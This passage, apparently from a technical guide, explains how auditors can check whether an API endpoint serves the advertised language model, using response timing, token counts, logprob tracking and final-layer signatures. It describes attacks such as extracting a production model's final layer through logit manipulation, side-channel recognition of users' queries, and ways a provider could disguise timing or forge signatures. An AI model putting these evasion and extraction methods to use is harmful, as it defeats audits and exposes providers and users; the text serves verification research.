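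Reference answers also go out of date. When Fang and colleagues retested 11 of their reference endpoints after six months, ten still agreed with their original answers. The other, GLM-5, disagreed on 16.5 percent of questions, up from 4.2 percent. An auditor still using the old GLM-5 answers might have blamed an honest reseller for a change in the reference endpoint itself.

If the developer's own endpoint is the reference, the test can show whether a reseller serves the same model as the developer, but not whether the developer serves the model it advertises. If a developer quietly moves a flagship model's name to a cheaper model, a reseller that forwards calls to the developer will match the reference and pass, while a reseller that still serves the original model will fail.

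An auditor can only partly work around this. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing an endpoint's answers with ones saved from it earlier, which can reveal a change but not whether the earlier model was the advertised one. Comparing several hosts of the same closed model can expose one that differs from the rest. KBF accepted Claude Sonnet 4.6 through all five routes that Fang and colleagues tried, with mismatch rates between 5.75 and 6.44 percent. But if every host got its model from Anthropic, their agreement can't show that Anthropic supplied the model it had described.

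## Reading response times

An auditor who compares an endpoint's answers can also record when each piece of an answer arrives, without sending extra queries. A larger model needs more computation per token, so a small model sold under a large one's name should answer faster. But response times also depend on the provider's hardware, traffic from its other customers and the network, and the provider can change them at will.

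### Where the time goes

Most endpoints can stream a reply, sending the text in pieces as the model generates it. *Mirage* (2026) describes two stages of generation. In prefill, the model processes the prompt in parallel and produces the first token. In decode, it generates the remaining tokens one by one. The caller can measure the time to first token, which runs from sending the request to receiving the first token, and the inter-token time, which is the gap between one token and the next. With a time to first token of 0.4 seconds and an inter-token time of 20 milliseconds, a 300-token reply takes 0.4 + 299 × 0.02, or about 6.4 seconds.

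Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, divide the time to first token into gateway time (including network travel), queueing and prompt processing. They sent either a 64-token prompt or a very long one to small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and measured how well the time to first token distinguished the two. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certainty), the score was 0.997 for Anthropic's API, 0.992 for Google's and 0.793 for OpenAI's. A large difference in computation is therefore easy to detect over the internet. A short request sent just after the long one showed no measurable delay, so one customer's prompt doesn't noticeably delay another's on these services.

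Overall load still matters, because servers process many callers' requests in batches. New prompts slow down a batch and delay every reply in it. Researchers at Harvard served Qwen3.5-9B on one type of chip and cut the average time per output token by 57 percent by changing how bunched the incoming requests were.

Many providers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single step. Predictable text arrives faster because more of the drafted tokens pass. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes an attack that used the resulting pattern of packet sizes and steps to recognise users' queries with over 90 percent accuracy. The timing an auditor measures therefore depends on the text and on the drafting model, which a provider can replace while keeping the large model.

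Prompt caching shortens the time to first token by reusing earlier work on prompts that begin the same way. Gu audited 17 API providers in autumn 2024 and used this effect to detect caching at eight of them. A cache hit between prompts with the same beginning but different endings also shows that the model is a decoder-only transformer, in which each token depends only on earlier ones. Nearly all chat models have this design, so this rules out very little. The size of the speed-up isn't a reliable fingerprint either, since *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found it much smaller on Nvidia's H100 chips than on the older A100. Auditors mainly need to know about caching so that they can vary the start of each prompt, because responses to repeated questions will otherwise look unusually fast.

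### Identifying models by their rhythm

*LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of inter-token times as a fingerprint. It covered 16 small open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, run on the same consumer GPU. Even when models repeated identical text, the gaps between their tokens differed in length, regularity and the pattern of occasional spikes. The same models ran about ten times slower on a CPU.

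The researchers then moved the caller to another machine on the same local network, and finally to Sweden while the server stayed in Qatar. Over a network, the caller receives packets that may each hold several tokens, so the "Local network" and "Internet" columns below give the average gap between packets. The "Same machine" column gives the average gap between tokens.

| Model | Same machine | Local network | Internet |
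|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.9 ms | 3.2 ms | 57 ms |
| Phi 3 3.8B | 4.2 ms | 5.0 ms | 84 ms |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.2 ms | 6.4 ms | 125 ms |
| Granite 3 MoE 3B | 7.2 ms | 7.5 ms | 131 ms |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 ms | 10.3 ms | 176 ms |

Larger models were usually slower, but Granite, with 3 billion weights, was slower than Llama 2, with 7 billion. On the local network, the models were recognisable from their timing distributions, although the researchers did not report a classifier's accuracy there. Over the internet, the distributions overlapped too much for simple statistics to separate the models.

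The gaps between packets grew by a similar factor, usually 17 to 20, for nearly every model. The most likely explanation is that the connection bundled about that many tokens into each packet. Alhazbi and colleagues attribute the longer gaps to network conditions, but a steady delay moves every packet back equally and leaves the gaps unchanged, while random delays mostly cancel out in the average.

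To recover the fingerprint, the researchers computed 36 features from half-second windows of traffic, such as the packet rate, the regularity of the gaps between packets, and the correlation between gaps and packet sizes. They trained a neural network that reads the sequence of windows in both directions and gives more weight to the most informative parts. When trained on raw times and sizes, the network memorised its examples and failed on new ones. With the computed features, it recognised most of the 16 models with an F1 score above 0.85 on newly collected internet traffic. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of identifications that are right, and recall, the share of a model's samples that the classifier finds. The Phi models scored only about 0.6 to 0.7 because the network confused them with one another.

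They also tested ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, using about 50 minutes of traffic from each for training. The average F1 score was 85 percent on a different day, 74 percent from a different country and 71 percent through a VPN. Most errors were between models from the same company. These scores are far above chance, but they are weak evidence about current endpoints because they come from the companies' chat websites, not their APIs, and from older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

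The features also mix timing with packet size, so the scores don't show how much timing contributes. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, separated the two. They ran ten open models on their own server, sent each the same 60 prompts and tried to identify the models from encrypted traffic. A classifier with all 168 features was right 95.7 percent of the time on prompts it had not seen. With only the timing features, it was right 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Removing only the timing features did not change its accuracy.

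Packet sizes add little for an API auditor, who can read the text that encryption hides from an eavesdropper, so the 66.5 percent is the more relevant figure. Some of the information in the sizes may also not come from the model. The smallest burst of data in a reply was nearly constant for each model and took eight different values across the ten models. The researchers suggest metadata from the serving software as one possible cause. If that metadata includes the model's name, the classifier may partly be measuring the length of a label that the provider can edit.

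Accuracy also fell when the prompts or temperature changed. In a separate comparison using all the features, adding instructions around the prompts cut accuracy from 93.2 to 69.5 percent, and changing the temperature cut it to between 75 and 89 percent. An auditor should therefore use the same prompts and settings for the endpoint and the reference model, as in an equality test, and alternate between the two so that both face similar network conditions.

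### What a fast stream can rule out

Speed is more useful when an auditor can calculate a limit. To generate a token, a chip must read the weights from memory. For a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the minimum time per token on one chip as

t = p N / B

where p is the number of bytes per weight, N is the number of weights and B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second.

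Suppose a provider advertises Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight. The weights take up 140 gigabytes. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so one chip would take 42 milliseconds to read the weights for each token, which is 24 tokens per second. The weights don't fit on one H100, so the provider has to split them across several. With k chips, the reading time falls to 42/k milliseconds, but the chips must exchange results several times in each of the model's 80 layers. Erdil's approximation for the time these exchanges take in one layer is 8 × (√k − 1) microseconds.

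| H100 chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 156 tokens per second |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 236 tokens per second |
| 64 | 0.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 195 tokens per second |

Under these assumptions, H100s cannot generate a single reply faster than about 236 tokens per second, no matter how many are used. The calculation is crude but roughly consistent with market speeds in 2024, when the fastest provider using Nvidia chips served this model at about 150 tokens per second.

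If the endpoint streams 400 tokens per second, something in the description must be wrong or incomplete. A smaller model is one possibility, since the same provider served Llama 3 8B at about that speed. There are also several explanations that don't involve another model:

- Speculative decoding can yield several tokens each time the large model's weights are read.
- The provider may use newer chips, or chips such as Groq's that keep the weights in much faster on-chip memory.
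- The weights may be quantized. At 4 bits, the same calculation gives a limit of about 410 tokens per second. This is innocent only if the provider has not promised full precision.
- A gateway may have held back finished text and then released it quickly. Timing the whole reply from the moment of the request avoids this mistake.
- The provider may have returned a stored answer to a repeated question.

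A slow stream rules out almost no models, because even a small model can be slow on a busy server. Calculating a model's maximum speed also requires knowing its size, which developers of closed models rarely publish. For a mixture-of-experts model, the total size is not enough, because the model reads only some of its weights for each token. Qwen3 235B reads 22 billion weights per token, so its maximum speed is much closer to that of a small dense model than to that of a dense model with 235 billion weights.

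### The model or the serving stack?

Response times reflect the serving stack (the chips, software and network connection) at least as much as the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the values of the weights, which does not affect how long each multiplication takes, so a fine-tuned model should run at the same speed as its parent on the same server. Jet engine modulation in radar has a similar limit, because it identifies an engine that several aircraft may share. Pouryousef and colleagues could still distinguish Qwen3 14B from a version trained further on scientific reasoning, correctly identifying at least 96.7 percent of each model's samples. But the two models write different replies, which an auditor can compare directly.

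The comparison with engines makes timing look somewhat more reliable than it is. An engine gives similar readings wherever the aircraft flies, but the same weights produce output with different timing on different chips or under different loads. An auditor checking a reseller would need a classifier trained on one host's copy of a model to work on another host's copy, and neither study tested this. Alhazbi and colleagues suggest recalibrating the fingerprint when the hardware changes, but an outsider may not know that it has changed.

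Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, try to measure the model itself. They send prompts of different lengths, ask for very short replies and fit the response time to

T = β L ℓ² d + α

where L is the number of layers in the model, ℓ is the prompt length and d is the width of each layer. They find β and α by timing open models of known size, estimate d from token probabilities, and then solve for L. From L and d they calculate the number of weights.

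For models with at least 3 billion weights, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53 percent on average. An error of that size would put a 30-billion-weight model at 14 or 46 billion. The method may be accurate enough to expose an 8-billion-weight model sold as a 70-billion one, but not to tell models of similar size apart. The constant β depends on the speed of the chips and software, so the method works best when the reference models run on a similar setup. Even on the same setup, the Qwen 3.5 models needed a different β from the others. Ellis and colleagues have not tested the method across varied serving environments.

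Gateways make response times harder to interpret because they may send successive calls to different stacks. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, measured ten commercial gateways and found silent model substitutions and large differences in how stable the gateways' response times were. A sudden, lasting change in an endpoint's response times is still a good reason to repeat a test based on its answers, but new chips or a new route could also have caused the change.

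### How a provider can mask its timing

Many providers already blur inter-token times by sending several tokens in each message. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) estimated that OpenAI's models sent one token per message, Claude 3 Haiku six, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 18 and Gemini 1.5 Flash about 55. They think the providers did this to reduce network traffic or screen updates, not to hide anything. At 55 tokens per message, an auditor can measure only five gaps in a 300-token reply.

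McDonald and Bar Or were studying whether an eavesdropper could tell from encrypted traffic that a user was asking about money laundering. Against GPT-4o mini, a model that proved hard to protect, they tested three defences:

| Defence | Eavesdropper's score before and after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Padding each message with random filler | 97.5% to 92.9% | Extra data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% to 94.8% | Less smooth streaming |
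| Injecting fake packets | 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The scores measure how well the eavesdropper recognised the topic, not the model. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted padding after learning of the attack. Padding hides packet sizes from an eavesdropper, but it doesn't hide timing from a customer, who can ignore the filler. Batching also limits the timing a customer can measure, and it adds little delay. If each token takes 20 milliseconds, the first token in a group of five waits an extra 80 milliseconds. A provider can also switch streaming off, which leaves only the total response time to measure.

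Deliberate delay is a more serious problem for the auditor. Sun and Xiao built a system that hides cache hits by holding each early response until it would have been ready without the cache. It reduced an attacker's score on their 0-to-1 scale from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07. The version that predicts the right release time kept 98 percent of the servers' throughput and added at most a quarter of a second to the 90th-percentile time to first token. To imitate another model's timing, a provider would need different predictions, but it could base them on measurements of the genuine model.

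Alhazbi and colleagues assume that a dishonest reseller would not disguise its timing, because delays would make the service worse and arouse suspicion. That is reasonable for a reseller that secretly forwards calls to a commercial model and has no time to spare, but much less so for a provider that substitutes a small model for a large one. That provider can hold finished tokens in a buffer and release them at the large model's speed, while its chips work on other requests. Customers expecting that speed would not notice the delay.

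## Reading token counts and token probabilities

Most providers charge by the token, so an API response usually includes the number of input and output tokens. The input count depends on how the model divides text into tokens, so an unexpected count can indicate that a different model is responding or that the input included text the caller never sent. Some APIs also return token probabilities, which are more informative but increasingly hard to get.

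### What the input count depends on

A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which the developer chooses before training. The first Llama models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, while GPT-4's has about 100,000 and Llama 3's about 128,000. A larger vocabulary can include longer tokens, so the same text usually takes fewer of them. A model's weights work only with its own vocabulary, so a provider that substitutes another developer's model normally has to switch tokenizers too.

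The count also includes text around the message. Chat models use a template that marks where each turn begins and ends, and the provider may add a system prompt. For a message x,

billed input tokens = n(x) + c + a

where n(x) is the number of tokens in the message, c is the number in the template and a is the number in any added text. If the developer has published the tokenizer and template, the auditor can calculate n(x) + c and subtract it from the billed count.

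To find out where a surplus comes from, the auditor sends messages of different lengths. Added text raises every count by the same amount, whereas the effect of a different tokenizer usually grows with the message. These made-up counts show the difference:

| Message | Claimed model | Same model with added text | Model with another tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 12 | 37 | 13 |
| One paragraph | 120 | 145 | 131 |
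| Several pages | 2,400 | 2,425 | 2,620 |

Short English messages are a poor test because most vocabularies hold common words as single tokens. In Parikh's tests, one endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick returned exactly the same token counts as Gemma 4. Yet Gemma 4 used only three to five more tokens than Maverick on each of three short messages. Long passages, code and text in other languages should separate tokenizers better.

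Even a perfect match in token counts identifies only the tokenizer. Two Mistral releases that Parikh compared have the same counts because they share a tokenizer and a template. Quantized and fine-tuned versions of a model normally keep its tokenizer too.

### Text the caller did not send

In October 2026 Parikh sent the question "What is today's date?" to dozens of models through OpenRouter, without a system prompt. The question was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o, between 90 and 93 on Kimi K3, 181 on MiniMax M3, 211 on both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, and 1,247 on Grok 4.7. Differences between tokenizers are too small to explain a hundredfold gap on a one-line question.

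Grok 4.7's count was 1,235 tokens higher than GPT-4o's for every message Parikh tried, which is what a fixed block of added text would produce. From the second call on, 1,152 of the input tokens came from a prompt cache, so the added text must be the same each time. Its content is unknown. It could have been added by xAI, which develops Grok, or by OpenRouter, the gateway that handled every call.

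Parikh also compared endpoints that serve the same open model, which should produce the same token count for the same message. Of 95 endpoints, 19 billed more tokens than was usual for their model. Fifteen of those 19 still matched the advertised model in his one-word test, so extra tokens usually indicate a different configuration rather than a different model. For example, three Llama 3.3 70B endpoints each billed 25 extra tokens.

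One Kimi K2.5 endpoint billed 19 extra tokens, but only one extra token when Parikh sent his own system prompt. The provider was probably using a default prompt that the caller's prompt replaced. An auditor can sometimes remove hidden instructions by sending a system prompt, though the number of extra tokens on other endpoints stayed the same.

*AgentProv* includes a similar check on 75 endpoints of open models on OpenRouter. For 44 percent of them, the token counts didn't match the official chat template, in some cases because of an added system prompt. That is more than double Parikh's 20 percent, perhaps because he counted only endpoints with token counts above the usual one for their model. His comparison misses any template change that most providers of a model make.

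A normal token count does not rule out added text. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 all gave the correct date both times Parikh asked, though each request was billed at only 11 or 12 input tokens. GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models were also billed 11 tokens but did not give the correct date. A model's weights cannot contain today's date, so the models that answered correctly must have received it some other way. The provider may have added text without charging for it or supplied the date through another channel, so billed tokens are only a lower bound on added text.

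Token counts are the provider's own figures. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026), which examines providers that lengthen answers to increase the bill, has to assume that the reported counts are accurate. An auditor with the right tokenizer can recount the tokens in a visible answer. But as *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) explains, most major providers also charge for hidden reasoning, which the auditor cannot recount. A provider that substitutes a model could also run the claimed model's tokenizer and report that count, losing a little revenue whenever the substitute's count was higher. A wrong count is therefore useful evidence of a problem, but a correct one is only weak evidence that the provider is running the claimed model.

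### What token probabilities add

Logprobs are the natural logarithms of a model's token probabilities. Some APIs return them for the chosen token and perhaps the 5 to 20 most likely ones. A probability of 67 percent has a logprob of about −0.40. An auditor would need about 2,500 answers to estimate a probability of 50 percent from text alone with a standard error of one percentage point, whereas a single response with logprobs gives the probability directly.

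*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that comparing an endpoint's logprobs with those from a local copy of the claimed model is not a reliable test. The same weights gave different logprobs for the same tokens when run with different serving software and on two types of Nvidia chip. Computers round numbers at each step, so doing the arithmetic in a different order gives slightly different results. Commercial servers add more variation by processing many callers' requests together.

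These small differences can change the text itself. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services, with sampling switched off so that the model always chose its most likely token. None of the answers exactly matched those from their local copy. Cai and colleagues consider logprobs the strongest evidence available from software alone, but not accurate enough to verify a model in production. Requiring identical values will reject honest providers, but allowing for the noise may let quantization go undetected. The test also requires a local copy of the weights, so it can't be used on closed models.

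### Tracking an endpoint over time

Noise matters less when an auditor compares an endpoint with its own past behaviour, because the hardware and software usually stay the same and random variation averages out. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token with its logprobs, and repeat this several times in each of two periods. They then calculate

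S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|

where ā_i and b̄_i are the average logprobs of token i in the two periods and n is the number of different tokens that appeared. If two tokens averaged −0.50 and −1.20 in the first period and −0.53 and −1.11 in the second, S would be (0.03 + 0.09) / 2, or 0.06. To judge whether that is large, they use the same shuffling method as the MMD test.

Chauvin and colleagues tested their method on 290 altered versions of five open models. The alterations included fine-tuning, removing weights and adding random noise to the weights. The table compares the method with the text-based MMD test and with a set of 100 algebra questions. The score is the probability that an altered model produces a larger test statistic than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are calculated for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices.

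| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD test on text | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two scores overlap, so the clearest advantage of logprob tracking over the algebra questions is its lower cost. Logprob tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less.

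The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models, whose users might have expected the weights to stay fixed. They could not confirm these changes, so they counted only very large shifts. They also asked some of the providers about earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

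A shift in logprobs does not show what changed. In one case on the provider Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because only the tokenizer's output had changed. New chips or serving software can also shift logprobs. Logprob tracking is therefore best used to decide when to run a more expensive test.

### A signature in the final layer

With enough logprobs, an auditor can learn something about the weights themselves. A language model condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, h, and its final layer converts this list into a score for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary:

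z = W h

W is a table of weights with v rows and d columns, and z is the list of v scores. Since d is much smaller than v, a given model cannot produce most lists of scores.

Suppose there are only three tokens and d is 1, with W = (1, 2, −1). If h is 0.5, the scores are (0.5, 1, −0.5), and if h is 3, they are (3, 6, −3). The scores for every prompt lie on the same line in three-dimensional space. A model with a different final layer has a different line. In a real model, the line becomes a d-dimensional subspace, a flat region inside the v-dimensional space of all possible scores. Logprobs are the scores minus a constant, so subtracting their average gives the same kind of subspace.

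This lets an auditor measure d, which is 4,096 for Llama 3 8B and 8,192 for Llama 3 70B. Both models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If an auditor collected 9,000 complete lists of logprobs from the 70B model, 8,192 would be linearly independent, and the rest would be linear combinations of those. From the 8B model, only 4,096 would be independent. An endpoint selling the smaller model as the larger one would fail this test regardless of its system prompt.

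Two groups showed in 2024 that this worked on commercial models. The APIs returned only a few logprobs at a time, but they also let callers raise the scores of chosen tokens, so the researchers could get the logprob of each token in turn. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, up to a mathematical transformation, for less than $20. OpenAI confirmed their values of d, 1,024 and 2,048. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta measured d for GPT-3.5 Turbo at between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true value was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would inflate the measurement. Carlini and colleagues found the exact number but withheld it at OpenAI's request.

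The subspace can also help distinguish a change of prompt from a change of weights, which is difficult with text alone. A hidden system prompt changes h but does not change W, so the outputs stay in the same subspace. Full fine-tuning changes W and therefore the subspace. When Finlayson and colleagues compared versions of a small Pythia model saved at different points in its training, an output from one version fitted only that version's subspace. However, this method cannot detect fine-tuning that leaves the final layer unchanged.

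### Signatures that are hard to forge

A provider that has measured a model's subspace can adjust a cheaper model's logprobs to fit it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a pattern that would be harder to copy. Most models scale h to a standard length just before the final layer, which places it on a sphere. The final layer stretches and rotates that sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse, so genuine outputs lie on this ellipse as well as in the subspace. The verifier checks an output by reversing the stretching and testing whether the result has the standard length.

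The researchers tested this on four open models by adjusting each model's outputs to fit the others' subspaces. They could still identify the true source from the ellipse, because its outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse than any other model's.

Copying an ellipse from outputs alone takes about d(d + 3)/2 outputs, compared with d for a subspace. If d is 4,096, the ellipse takes 8.4 million outputs and the subspace takes 4,096. The researchers estimated that collecting enough outputs would cost more than $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-weight model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. Fitting the ellipse for a model of that size could take thousands of years of computation.

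This protection applies only to closed models, because anyone can calculate the ellipse from published weights. With a closed model, the auditor faces the same obstacle as a forger and needs the developer's help. The researchers suggest that developers could give the ellipse to a trusted third party, which could check disputed outputs.

A later method needs only the order of the tokens from most to least probable. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, point out that the final layer makes most orders impossible. In their example with seven tokens and a d of 3, only 352 of the 5,040 orders can occur. They prove that constructing a final layer to fit a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The proof does not rule out forging individual rankings without constructing such a layer.

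One training step, or storing the weights at lower precision, changed the signature completely. The signature could therefore expose quantization, but an auditor relying on it would also reject an honest provider whose contract allows quantization. Distinguishing closely related models also takes a long ranking. In a test with Olmo 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version, the auditor would have needed the order of the top 2,481 tokens.

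### What the APIs still return

Cai and colleagues surveyed well-known providers in March 2025 and found that none returned complete logprobs. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 logprobs per token, and Google's Vertex AI returned up to five. Together and Cohere returned only the logprob of the chosen token, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock returned none. OpenAI and Google had already restricted their APIs in response to the 2024 attacks on the final layer.

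Later in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues requested logprobs from 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, and 164 (23 percent) returned some, including endpoints for every available xAI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open models. By June 2026, Finlayson and colleagues described access to token probabilities as "increasingly rare". These surveys are too old to show which major APIs still return logprobs in December 2026, but an auditor can check any endpoint with one request. Five or 20 values are enough to track changes, but far too few for the final-layer signatures unless the API offers a way to get the rest.

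Where logprobs are missing, an auditor can still detect changes to the model behind an endpoint by using prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call these border inputs. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and a change to the model raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises only from 50 to 50.25 percent. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99 percent, so an endpoint that used to return each token about half the time now almost always returns the same one.

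To find border inputs, the auditor sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. On most of the commercial APIs tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. In their controlled tests, it was about as accurate as methods that use logprobs and cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

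## Ruling out innocent causes of a mismatch

An endpoint that runs the advertised model can still fail a fingerprint test. The provider may have added a system prompt, lowered the precision, switched off reasoning or moved to new chips, or a gateway may have spread the calls over several hosts. An auditor should check these explanations before suspecting that the provider substituted another model.

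Innocent causes are more likely to mislead equality tests than closed-set attribution, which works as long as the claimed model remains the closest match. Parikh ran both on 96 endpoints of 13 open models. He compared each endpoint with the pooled answers of the same model's other providers, and 22 differed by more than chance could easily explain. When he matched those 22 against his list of 94 models, 18 still came out as the advertised model, so most of the differences seemed to be between hosts serving the same model.

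### Added system prompts

An added prompt changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow it, so an equality test may reject the right model. *AgentProv* measured how often this happens with five small open models. It compared each model with and without one of three system prompts, keeping the weights and sampling settings fixed, so every rejection was false. The table shows how many of the five models each test rejected.

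| Added prompt | MMD test | Rank test | Tool-choice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| About 50 tokens of customer-service instructions | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Overall, the MMD test wrongly rejected 67 percent of the cases and the rank test 53 percent. Each test covered only 15 cases, all on models with fewer than 2 billion weights, so these figures don't measure how often honest commercial endpoints would fail. Hidden prompts also seem fairly uncommon. In the paper's token-count scan of 75 endpoints, 44 percent departed from the official chat template, but only nine had the constant surplus of tokens that indicates added text. Five of those nine had a surplus of one token.

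The last column of the table shows the paper's own method, which ignores the wording of the answer. The auditor gives the model 20 tasks, 50 times each, with several equivalent tools for each task, such as three email tools named after different mail services, and records which tool it calls. An MMD test then compares these choices with the reference model's. An instruction about tone seldom changes which tool a model prefers, yet the method separated all 630 pairings of 36 different models. If an endpoint fails a text test but passes this one, an added prompt is a more likely explanation than a different model. However, when the researchers added the kind of instructions that software agents use, the method wrongly rejected two of six models.

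Attribution still works under a system prompt, but less accurately. With 31 questions asked twice, Parikh identified 98 percent of models without a system prompt, 89 percent with "You are a helpful assistant." and 86 percent when the prompt gave the model a persona called Ava. Across all the test sizes he tried, the generic prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points and the persona by 9 to 16. Asking each question four times raised accuracy to 94 percent with the generic prompt and 91 percent with the persona.

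A style instruction can hide the pattern that a detection method looks for in short answers. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to detect stolen system prompts by comparing answers. On a short-answer task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, their detection score was 0.978, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding one sentence that asked for a formal academic tone cut the score to 0.547. On exam questions, the same sentence made almost no difference (0.855 before and 0.863 after). They were trying to detect a prompt rather than a model, so the result doesn't measure how often an auditor would misidentify the weights.

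The effect of a hidden system prompt also depends on the questions asked. On average, the system prompt accounted for 24 percent of the variation in the answers that Chen and colleagues collected, but the share ranged from 2 percent on exam questions to 43 percent on school mathematics problems. Questions with one accepted answer are least affected by hidden prompts, but they tend to get the same answer from every model.

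### Rounding that depends on other customers

The same request can produce different text even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to the number of requests a server is handling at once.

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

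When a server processes a large batch of requests, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, the software may split each sum across several cores to keep them all busy and then combine the partial results, which changes the order of the additions. Batch size depends on what other customers are doing, so the auditor cannot see or control it.

The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. The lab asked Qwen3 235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and later near-ties produced the other variants. With software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.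 But in a speed test on a smaller model, that software took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown of about 34 percent, which is still a good commercial reason to leave the feature off.

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) shows how easily an auditor could mistake this noise for a change of model. Zhu and Zhang asked a model to rank ten candidate solutions to a problem. They sent 100 such requests at a temperature of zero, then sent the same requests again at least 24 hours later. They had publicly committed in advance to a pass mark of 99 identical rankings. Only 78 were identical, although every label in the responses was unchanged.

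Their follow-up experiment makes an overnight update an unlikely explanation, because repeats agreed about as often on the same day (80.5 percent) as on different days (80 percent). Across four providers, typical same-day agreement ranged from 74 to 88 percent. The measure was also strict, since swapping any two of the ten candidates counted as a failure. In the original test, the top candidate was the same in 95 of the 100 pairs.

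Zhu and Zhang then ran a model on their own server, using software designed to remove the effect of batch size. Rankings disagreed 1.3 percent of the time when the server was quiet and 10.8 percent when it was handling eight other streams of requests. Heavy load can therefore produce about as much disagreement as they saw on commercial endpoints, though this doesn't prove that load caused the disagreement there.

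Rounding noise can change a model's output even at a temperature of zero, so differing text is no evidence of a different model. Noise affects statistical tests less, because they compare how often each answer appears, but it can still distort them. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding noise shifts token probabilities most when they lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and answers in this range are the ones that distinguish one model from another. The best check is to test the reference model against itself at different hours and measure how large a difference noise alone produces. If the reference model agrees with itself only 80 percent of the time, 78 percent agreement with the API is ordinary, though it would look alarming against a target of 99 percent. Short answers also help, because they give near-ties between tokens fewer chances to occur.

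### Lower precision and disabled reasoning

Quantization changes the scores permanently, so repeating a test will not remove the effect. *AgentProv* compared two models with quantized copies of themselves. At 8 bits, the MMD, rank and tool-choice tests all accepted both copies. At 4 bits, the MMD and rank tests rejected both, and the tool-choice test rejected one. An auditor who suspects quantization should therefore rerun the test against a reference at the precision the provider declares. If the mismatch disappears, quantization explains it.

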